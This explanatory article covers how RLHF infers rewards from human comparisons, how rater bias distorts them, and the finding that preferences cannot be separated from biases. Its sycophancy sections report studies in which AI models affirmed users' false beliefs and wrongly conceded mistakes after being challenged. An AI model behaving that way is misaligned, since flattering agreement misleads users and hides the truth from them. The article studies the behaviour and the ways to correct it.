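# Recovering true preferences from biased human feedback in RLHF

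## How a reward is inferred from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write down a formula for what they want. For example, no simple program measures whether an explanation is clear or a reply is kind, but people can usually say which of two replies they like better. RLHF converts many such choices into a numerical score, called the reward, and then trains the system to produce outputs that score well.

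Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, training simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their raters preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. RLHF has since become one part of what Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after its initial training on web text. Post-training now also includes reinforcement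 learning on tasks with checkable answers, but RLHF still dominates the part that deals with style and hard-to-quantify preferences, so errors in human judgement can still directly affect the finished system.

People make errors when they compare outputs, and the standard method treats those errors as random. If the errors are systematic, the learned reward becomes biased in the same direction, and the problem is then to infer what the raters would have preferred without that bias.

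### The three steps

Suppose a user asks a language model why the sky is blue, and the model writes two responses. Response A explains in two sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B gives the same explanation over five paragraphs.

The first step is to collect comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for this and, to save time, had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. Their training set for this step covered about 33,000 prompts.

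The second step is to fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. It is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs this score. Training adjusts the model so that the responses raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

In the third step, the developers optimise the policy, meaning the system in training, seen as a rule for choosing responses. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers without human review, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is only accurate on text similar to what the raters saw.

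Published recipes tend to number the steps differently because they begin with a round of training on example answers that people wrote. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular shortcut that merges the second and third steps, training the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The method keeps the usual assumption about how raters choose, so bias in their choices can enter the policy just as easily.

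### From choices to scores

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two responses. The model gives the chance that a rater picks A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side applies the logistic function to the reward gap multiplied by β, the rationality parameter. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that A is preferred, and the chance rises towards 100% as the gap widens in favour of A. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other.

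*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the formula can also be derived from a model of rater error. Each response has a fixed value to the rater. When choosing, the rater perceives that value plus a random disturbance and picks whichever response looks better. If the disturbances are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, the logistic formula follows exactly. This step assumes that raters are unbiased, because the disturbances come from the same distribution whether a response is long or short, flattering or blunt. The model is also called Boltzmann-rational choice.

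To fit the reward model, developers minimise a loss over all the recorded comparisons. With β set to 1, as most work does without comment, the loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function. Say 73% of raters choose A. A reward model that scores A and B equally has an average loss of 0.69 on this pair. With A ahead by 1, the average loss falls to 0.58, which is the lowest it can go. With A ahead by 3 it rises to 0.86, worse than having no opinion, because the 27% of raters who chose B now count as very surprising. The best gap is always the logarithm of the odds, here log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. So the fitted reward is a restatement of how often people chose each response, and nothing in the loss refers to why they chose it.

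### What β does, and what it hides

β measures how reliably a rater picks the response with the higher reward. At β = 0 the rater tosses a coin. At very high β the rater picks the better response every time, however small the difference.

The 73% implies a reward gap of 1 if β is 1, but a gap of only 0.5 if β is 2, because the product of β and the gap is the same in both cases. A fairly careless rater with a clear preference therefore makes the same choices, at the same rates, as a careful rater with a mild one. Even when raters are unbiased, their choices alone do not determine the size of the preference. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires a calibration task with a known true reward, and that most tasks lack one.

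Assuming the wrong value for β, the reliability of raters, does little damage if β is the same everywhere. In the solution that Rafailov and colleagues give for the third step, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for drift, which developers tune anyway. (They and Ouyang and colleagues also write the strength of that penalty as β, but it is unrelated to rater reliability.) The damage is greater when reliability varies. Suppose the true gap in reward between two responses is 0.5 on each of two prompts, but a careful rater with β = 2 judges the first prompt and a tired rater with β = 1 judges the second. They will pick the better response 73% and 62% of the time, respectively. A reward model that assumes β = 1 throughout will fit gaps of 1 and 0.5, so the policy will be pushed twice as hard on the first prompt even though the true gaps are equal. The reward model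 will still rank the responses correctly on both prompts.

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a rater who always picks the better response reveals the order of the responses but not how far apart they are in quality. Measuring those gaps requires some randomness in the rater's choices.

The choices also do not determine the zero point of the scale. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to the question about the sky leaves r(A) − r(B) unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent functions also lead to the same optimal policy. This ambiguity is harmless, and developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the example answers written by their raters scored zero on average.

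In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if an unlimited amount of data would determine it under stated assumptions. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same data, so no amount of data could distinguish them. "β is 1 and the gap is 1" and "β is 2 and the gap is 0.5" are observationally equivalent, so the gap is not identifiable from comparisons unless β is fixed. Any claim that a method recovers the true reward is therefore relative to the assumptions behind it.

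### Noise and bias

Noise here means errors that favour no particular kind of output and average out with more data. Bias means errors that lean in a consistent direction, so collecting more data does not average them out.

Suppose 1,000 raters compare the two explanations of the sky, and 550 of them prefer the short one, A, but 100 raters record the wrong choice. If the errors are random, they affect about 55 of the votes for A and 45 of the votes for B, so A still wins with about 540 votes. If all 100 errors come from raters who prefer A but choose B because it looks more thorough, A gets only 450 votes and loses.

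The first result holds in general. Flipping 10% of labels at random turns a preference of p into 0.1 + 0.8p, which is above one half whenever p is. With few labels, the wrong response can still win a majority by chance. For example, random flips reduce a 73% preference to 68%. The majority label from eleven raters would then be wrong about one time in ten, compared with one in twenty without the flips. With a thousand raters, it would almost never be wrong.

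Random noise shrinks the inferred reward gaps even with unlimited data. After 10% random flips, a true gap of 1 looks like 0.78 and a true gap of 3 looks like 1.83. Anyone who knows the flip rate can correct for this. Christiano and colleagues built an error rate into their model, assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random. Half of those random answers agree with the rater's preference, so the assumption amounts to 5% flipped labels, and their model never predicts more than 95% agreement on any pair. This is a sensible correction for inattention, but the model has no term for a rater's systematic bias.

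A systematic bias among raters shifts the inferred reward itself. Suppose a short answer A has a true reward 1 higher than a long answer B, β = 1, and raters choose as if B's length added 1.5 to its reward. The effective gap is then −0.5, so only 38% of raters choose A. Adding more raters would only make the estimate of that 38% more precise. The reward model will fit the data perfectly by scoring B 0.5 higher than A.

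Those choices could also mean that the raters have no bias and like B better by 0.5. We cannot tell the two explanations apart from the choices, just as we could not tell the two values of β apart, but this time which response is better depends on which explanation is correct. Comparing other pairs of responses does not help without an assumption about the form of the bias.

Real datasets make this worse in one respect, because they contain only a few comparisons on each of thousands of prompts. The reward model therefore has to generalise by learning which features of the text correlate with being chosen. If raters tend to prefer long answers across many prompts, length will be one of those features. Lambert lists length bias among the known complications of RLHF.

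The usual quality checks would not catch a bias that raters share, such as a taste for long answers. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of raters 77.3% of the time. Disagreement of that size shows that the task is hard or subjective, but agreement rates are little help in detecting bias, because raters who all lean towards long answers will agree more often as a result. The reward model's accuracy has the same limitation. In their tests, the model predicted the choices of raters outside its training group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters inside it. This is good evidence that it had learned something the raters shared, but that could be a preference or a bias. A reward model that picks up the raters' taste for length will score better on this test than one that does not.

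### Whether there is a true preference to recover

All of this assumes that there is a true reward, which is the score an output would get from the rater's preference without the bias. In the example, the true reward puts the short explanation ahead by 1, before length affects the comparison.

Some researchers doubt that a true reward function always exists. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as learning an estimate of the true reward function, but adds in a footnote that there may be none where people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent standards, as with aesthetics. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research according to which people often construct a preference while answering the question. Lambert raises the broadest doubt in *Lecture 8*, part of a course based on his book. The usual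 justification for reducing preferences to one number is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that a person whose preferences satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising a single utility function. Lambert thinks essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular and have many dimensions.

Comparing the Bradley–Terry model's predictions with raters' choices can reveal circular preferences. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer C to A, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern. The model's best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, which clearly doesn't match the choices. This check can't reveal a consistent bias towards longer responses, because scores can reproduce that bias exactly.

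"Essentially none" is probably too strong a description of all human comparisons. Raters asked for the capital of France do not construct their view on the spot, and a 69.6% success rate on unfamiliar raters would be hard to get if preferences were mostly drift. The doubt is much more serious for questions of tone or taste, where there may be nothing to recover.

Experimenters can get around the doubt by fixing the true reward themselves. In some of their runs, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that compared the clips and always chose the one with the higher score in the underlying task. They therefore knew the true reward exactly and could measure how close the trained system came to it. The program never made a mistake, so an experimenter who wants to study how to correct for bias has to add some to its choices.

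## Raters who favour agreement, and what training does with that bias

Researchers have traced raters' preference for agreement further than any other bias, from the labels through the reward model to the trained system. Suppose a user writes that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. A rater may prefer a reply that agrees over one that explains that air scatters blue light, and if enough raters do, training pushes the model towards telling people they are right. Researchers call the result sycophancy, meaning that the model affirms a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong.

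### How strongly people reward agreement

The best-known evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the oldest Claude model tested wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

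The team then looked for a cause in the training data. They drew 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on those features predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

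Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, other things being equal. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, going from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.24. A bias of that size will reverse a preference only when raters otherwise see little difference between the true answer and the false one.

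Agreement is more likely to beat accuracy on hard questions. Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 common misconceptions and scored replies to them with the reward model behind Claude 2. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply outscored them 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the belief, so their mistakes probably came from being unable to tell which reply was right rather than from being flattered. The test was also deliberately hard, since each sycophantic reply was the one that a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

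A more basic limitation of the regression is that users are often right, and a rater who rewards agreement with a correct claim has made no error. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated correct claims from incorrect ones by having a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid. The model also judged how far each response endorsed the claim. The study then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable. The table gives that margin, in percentage points, for hh-rlhf and two other datasets.

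| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, the data Sharma's team used, raters favour agreement much more strongly with valid factual claims than with invalid moral ones. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own prompts, voters strongly favour agreement with invalid moral claims. Annotators for Community Alignment, recruited in five countries to capture diverse values, lean slightly against agreement. The bias therefore depends heavily on who is rating and what they are rating.

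If most users in a dataset are right, raters will tend to choose responses that agree with the user, and a reward model may learn to score agreement highly in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that raters could then reward the right responses for the right reasons and still produce a reward model that favours agreeing with people who are wrong.

### From leaning labels to a gap in reward

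Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how bias in the labels reaches the trained model. Their analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them as well as the Bradley–Terry formula allows.

For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, the reward gap is the mean learned reward of the responses that agree minus the mean learned reward of those that correct the user. Both means weight each response by how often the model produces it before training. The sign of the gap shows which kind of response the reward model scores higher on average. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, the difference between two responses' learned rewards equals the log odds that raters choose the first over the second. The reward gap is then the average log odds that raters choose the agreeing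 response over the correcting one, taken over all such pairs with the same weighting.

The gap can point the opposite way from the simple win rate. Suppose four fifths of the agreeing responses beat a typical correction 70% of the time, and the remaining fifth are so bad that they win only 2% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 56% of comparisons overall, but the average log odds are about −0.1, because a 2% win rate is much further from even odds on the log scale than a 70% one. An audit that only counts how often agreement wins would miss this.

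When raters' preferences are circular, the average log odds no longer equal the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing responses and two correcting ones, in which raters usually prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. The average log odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07. They also prove that the reward gap has the same sign as the average log odds whenever those log odds are far enough from zero, compared with the model's average error on pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response.

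They suggest that a rater may favour an agreeing reply because it seems kinder or because the rater shares the misconception. The second possibility leads them to conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. The Chatbot Arena margin on invalid moral claims fits this conjecture. The overall margins do not obviously support it, since Chatbot Arena's is slightly below that of hh-rlhf, where crowdworkers judged responses as if the requests were their own.

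### A worked example with four responses

In this example, the model has four possible replies to the earlier user who thinks the sky reflects the sea. A correction's true reward is 1 higher than that of an agreeing reply in the same style, but raters choose as if agreement added 1.5 to a reply's reward. The example uses a bias several times larger than anything in Sharma's regression so that its effects are easy to see.

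| Response | Share before training | True reward | Learned reward | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm agreement | 10% | 0 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Curt agreement | 30% | −1 | 0.5 | 26% |
| Explained correction | 20% | 1 | 1 | 29% |
| Curt correction | 40% | 0 | 0 | 21% |

The mean learned reward is 0.75 for agreement and 0.33 for correction, a gap of 0.42 in favour of agreement. The true reward would instead favour correction by 1.08.

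The last column follows from the standard solution for reward maximisation with a drift penalty:

share after ∝ share before · exp(k · r)

Here r is the learned reward, and k, the reciprocal of the drift penalty's strength, measures how strongly training optimises for r. The table uses k = 1. (Shapira and colleagues write k as β, which is again unrelated to rater reliability.) Training raises agreement from 40% of replies to 50%. With unbiased raters, the same training would have cut it to 18%.

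### Why the starting policy matters

The general result is a covariance. Let A be 1 for an agreeing response and 0 for a correcting one. Training then changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(A, exp(k · r)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the responses the starting policy produces, and Z is the average of exp(k · r) over those same responses. The covariance is positive when agreeing responses tend to have above-average values of exp(k · r). For light training, meaning small k, the expression is close to

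k · p · (1 − p) · (reward gap)

where p is the rate of agreement before training. In the example this gives 1 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.42, or 0.10, which matches the rise from 40% to 50%. The factor p(1 − p) also means that a model that almost never agrees with the false belief has little to amplify. At p = 1% the factor is about 0.01, so even a sizeable reward gap would barely move a lightly trained model.

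With the same raters and reward model, suppose the starting policy instead produces the four replies 5%, 35%, 50% and 10% of the time, in the order of the table. It still agrees with the user 40% of the time, but its agreement is now usually curt and its corrections usually come with an explanation. The reward gap becomes −0.21, and training with k = 1 lowers agreement to 35%. Training on the same biased labels has therefore made the first model more sycophantic and this one less so. The bias still did harm here, because training with unbiased raters would have lowered agreement much further.

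Heavier training can reverse the direction again. With k = 4, agreement in the second model rises to 45%, because the warm agreement has the highest reward of any reply, and strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring replies over the average. Shapira and colleagues give a similar example in which stronger optimisation eventually favours a rare, very high-scoring correction. A test for sycophancy after light training therefore does not establish what effect heavier training with the same reward model will have.

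They prove a matching result for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N corresponds to a larger k.

### Tests on existing reward models

To measure how often the reward gap favours agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored all the replies with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward.

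That is a lot of prompts on which to favour the wrong answer, although the reward model favoured correction on most prompts. The instructions may have inflated or reduced the figure. A model told to support the user may write in a more encouraging style, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the gap could come from style. Agreement is also not always an error on these prompts. For example, one prompt in the paper asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

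The second experiment is a better test of the theory because it checks the direction in which sycophancy changes. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the measured gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As predicted, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. They also compared one model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards, but a single pair of models is weak evidence. All of these tests start from an existing reward model rather than from the labels, so the link from biased raters to a biased reward model rests on the theorem.

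The covariance result helps make sense of a finding from 2023. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model for best-of-N sampling, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, two of the three rose, including one that had fallen under best-of-N. These results are less puzzling if whether a biased reward model raises or lowers sycophancy depends on the prompts, the starting model and the amount of optimisation, although neither team measured the covariances for Claude 2.

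Sycophancy also has sources other than biased labels. Claude 2 already showed some sycophancy when its reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues think earlier stages of its training probably contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training. A model's sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that its raters favoured agreement.

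### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to correct the reward by subtracting a fixed amount from every response that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common than it was at the start:

penalty = (1/k) · log(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(k · r) over agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. Of all the policies that meet the constraint, the resulting one stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

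In the four-response example, the penalty is 0.40, which brings agreement back from 50% to 40%. This is still well above the 18% that unbiased raters would have given. Recovering the true reward would take a penalty of 1.5, the full size of the bias, and that number can't be derived from the formula. The correction prevents training from amplifying the bias, but it doesn't recover what the raters would have preferred without it.

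The minimal penalty is also theoretical so far. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it, and whether it preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty remains untested. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Using the minimal penalty would require a program that detects agreement and a way to tell when a user's belief is false. Agreement can be implicit, as when a reply accepts a false premise without comment, and training may lead the model to use wordings that the detector misses.

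### Confident wording

Assertiveness, like agreement, can sway raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment that varied the assertiveness and complexity of responses. Annotators preferred the more assertive responses, and assertiveness also distorted their judgements of which responses contained errors. They gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency in their overall preference scores.

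Asking raters to mark errors separately, then using those marks to adjust their preferences, is an unreliable way to correct the bias because confident wording distorts the marks as well. The same study reports preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models disproportionately assertive. Shapira's covariance applies here unchanged, since A can stand for any feature of a response. Whether training makes a model more or less assertive therefore again depends on what the starting model writes.

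### Raters who contradict themselves

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines raters whose answers are unstable. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Among pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

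Ghafouri and colleagues argue that swings like these do not go equally in both directions, as noise would. Their evidence comes from the dataset in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half.

The paper's headline claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix supports a lower figure. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 points as the threshold for harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, or 11.3% if the simulation covered all 150. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11.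 Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from, but only the 17 changes result from removing inconsistent raters.

The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It is the variance of a rater's scores on prompts about the same theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance of random groups of that rater's scores. But Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from harmless to severe, so a careful rater who gives 20 to a mild prompt about self-harm and 90 to a severe one adds to the variance just as an erratic rater would. Some of the 13-point difference could therefore reflect whether raters judge by severity or by topic.

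A rater who always rewards agreement would pass any test of consistency, so methods that down-weight suspect labels need some other sign of bias. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for validity but not sufficient, and they leave open whether filtering raters by consistency improves a reward model.

### Distressed raters, a hypothesis

Some annotators work under stress or spend part of their time reviewing disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that sustained strain changes which responses these annotators reward, perhaps leading them to favour ones that offer immediate emotional validation, whether or not those responses agree with the user's beliefs. Nobody has yet shown that this further source of bias exists in preference data.

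In their model, each rater judges in some state, each state has its own rewards, and the reward model is fitted to the average of the resulting choices. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that rested raters prefer a measured reply to an effusive one 62% of the time, and distressed raters only 12% of the time. If 20% of the judgements come from distressed raters, the measured reply is preferred in 52% of comparisons. If 30% do, that falls to 47%, and the reward model will rank the effusive reply higher.

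Any such parameters are illustrative for now. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderation and safety labelling, with much less on people who rank ordinary responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose an audit but report no results. They note that raters under the same working conditions might all shift in the same direction, which agreement rates would not reveal. Records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks might reveal it, but the datasets available to outside researchers usually lack them.

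## Why choices alone cannot separate a preference from a bias

Suppose a short answer A has a true reward of 1 and a long answer B has a true reward of 0.5, but a rater adds 1 to B's reward because B is longer. B then looks better by 0.5, so with β = 1 the rater picks A about 38% of the time. The earlier example, in which A's true reward was higher by 1 and the length bias was 1.5, gave the same 38%, so we cannot tell from the choices how large the bias is, or even whether there is one.

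*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows how general this problem is. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from their actions. Choosing an answer is also an action, so the argument applies to raters.

### Planners and rewards

Their framework splits a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R scores each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner p is a map from reward functions to behaviour, so for any R it returns what the person would do if they wanted R. All of the person's skill, ignorance and bias belongs to the planner. A planner–reward pair is compatible with the person's behaviour π if

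p(R) = π

Mindermann and Armstrong set aside the problem of limited data by assuming that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Their planners return a single action, but the argument also holds if a rater's planner returns the probability of choosing each answer.

The Bradley–Terry model is one such planner. The rater in the example has a slightly different one, which adds 1 to the reward of long answers before applying the formula. At least three other pairs of planner and reward function predict the same choices.

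| Rater | True reward of A | True reward of B | Planner | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased towards length | 1 | 0.5 | Adds 1 to B, then β = 1 | 38% |
| Values length | 1 | 1.5 | β = 1 | 38% |
| Perverse | −1 | −0.5 | Subtracts 1 from B, then β = −1 | 38% |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Picks A 38% of the time, whatever the rewards | 38% |

The rater who values length has no bias. They may find the extra detail useful, which would make B the better answer for them. The perverse rater has the biased rater's numbers with every sign reversed. This rater would be better off with B but tends to pick whichever answer looks worse.

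Comparisons with other answers do not help. Suppose a muddled answer C is as short as A and has a true reward of 0 for the biased rater. That rater picks A over C 73% of the time, and so does the rater who values length, because the answers are equally short. The perverse rater scores A at −1 and C at 0 but tends to pick the answer they score lower, so they also pick A 73% of the time. If researchers compared answers with identical content but different lengths, they might find that length adds exactly 1 to an answer's appeal. This would measure the effect of length on choices but would not show whether that effect is a mistake.

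The model a developer gets depends heavily on which explanation they train on. Suppose a model initially gives A and B equally often, and training optimises the reward with the strength k = 4 from the previous section. Training on the biased rater's true reward makes the model give A 88% of the time, while training on the reward of the rater who values length makes it give B 88% of the time. The perverse rater's reward also favours B, but it would make the muddled C more common than A.

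Mindermann and Armstrong prove that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the observed behaviour. Observed behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

They also adapt a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best possible policy. Whatever policy a system follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose one of two answers is worth 1 and the other −1, but the system can't tell which is which. Always giving the same answer risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever answer is better, and no policy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

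Rival explanations are often less contrived than a rater who seeks out bad answers. In an earlier post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch might trigger coercive brain surgery on an agent that wants to press the first button. It might lift a social obligation from an agent that always preferred the second button, or it might change which button gives the agent pleasure. The agent behaves the same way in all three cases. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports a similar equivalence between a biased user in one environment and an unbiased user in a rescaled one.

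### Whether simplicity can settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits their data, a habit known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that this habit does not separate a rater's preferences from their biases, even though it sounds needlessly complicated to suppose that the rater has the opposite preferences and picks the answer they like less.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. A program for the length example could have one function for the rater's reward and another for how the rater chooses. For the biased rater, the instruction "add 1 if the answer is long" is in the choosing function. Moving it into the reward function gives the rater who values length, without making the program longer. Adding a minus sign in each function gives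 the perverse rater.

The general proof works the same way. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that is compatible with a person's behaviour, and suppose its program is n bits long. A short extra instruction applies p to R, which yields the behaviour π. Another short instruction then turns π into any of three degenerate pairs:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a fully rational planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
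- a planner that always picks the lowest reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Each of these takes at most n + c bits, where c is the length of the extra instructions. No compatible pair takes fewer than n bits, so all three are within c bits of the simplest explanation. The true pair and its mirror image, in which the planner and the reward both have their signs reversed, are also within c bits of each other in complexity, because they differ by only a couple of minus signs.

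The value of c depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair requires an enormous program. Their result therefore covers only languages they call reasonable, in which operations such as applying a planner to a reward, or reversing both signs, take little code. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

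Compatible pairs of preferences and biases predict exactly the same behaviour, so no observation changes their relative probability. Any initial advantage that the choice of language gives one pair is therefore permanent. In most uses of Occam's razor, by contrast, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because new observations eventually outweigh any initial advantage it gives one theory.

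The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, but it doesn't show that the true pair is any more complicated. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is, and give three informal arguments. First, a realistic account of human bias contains a lot of detail. In experiments on anchoring, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner would have to include such differences. Second, judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions, so any verdict contains information that is not in the behaviour. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to read preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

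The preprint version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), considers other measures of simplicity in an appendix. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but other pairs could divide the complexity evenly and still be wrong.

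### Objections and replies

NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, published three reviews of the submitted draft. One reviewer praised its quality and originality. Another complained that it made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment on humans, and that ambiguity in rewards was already well known. This reviewer also argued that existing methods perform well enough in practice, even though they don't guarantee recovering the true reward. That is fair for tasks people do well, but less reassuring for the hard questions in Sharma's study, on which raters often failed to recognise the right answer.

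The remaining reviewer thought that the no-free-lunch result, the claim that nothing follows about the reward without assumptions about the planner, was in substance a theorem Everitt and colleagues had already proved. The reviewer also thought that the draft hadn't justified its assumption that the true pair is complex, arguing that the number of pairs within c bits of the simplest grows exponentially with c, so belonging to that group means little when c is large. After reading the response, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the score, but still saw little novelty in the no-free-lunch theorem. The published paper presents the claim about complexity as a conjecture.

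The support for that conjecture still has a gap. Human behaviour is complicated, so any program that reproduces it will be long. The true pair should be compared with the shortest such program, and it could be very complex and still be that program. If people have something like a reward and a biased planner in their heads, the shortest program might contain exactly those parts. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to run the true pair first and then discard its structure.

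*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) starts from the argument that a person's preferences and biases together carry more information than the person's behaviour. The true pair has to specify how much of each choice is a mistake, which makes its description longer unless a short program can work that out from the behaviour. This is a good reason to doubt that choosing the simplest pair that fits the behaviour will find the true one, but it isn't a proof, since nobody has shown that no such program exists.

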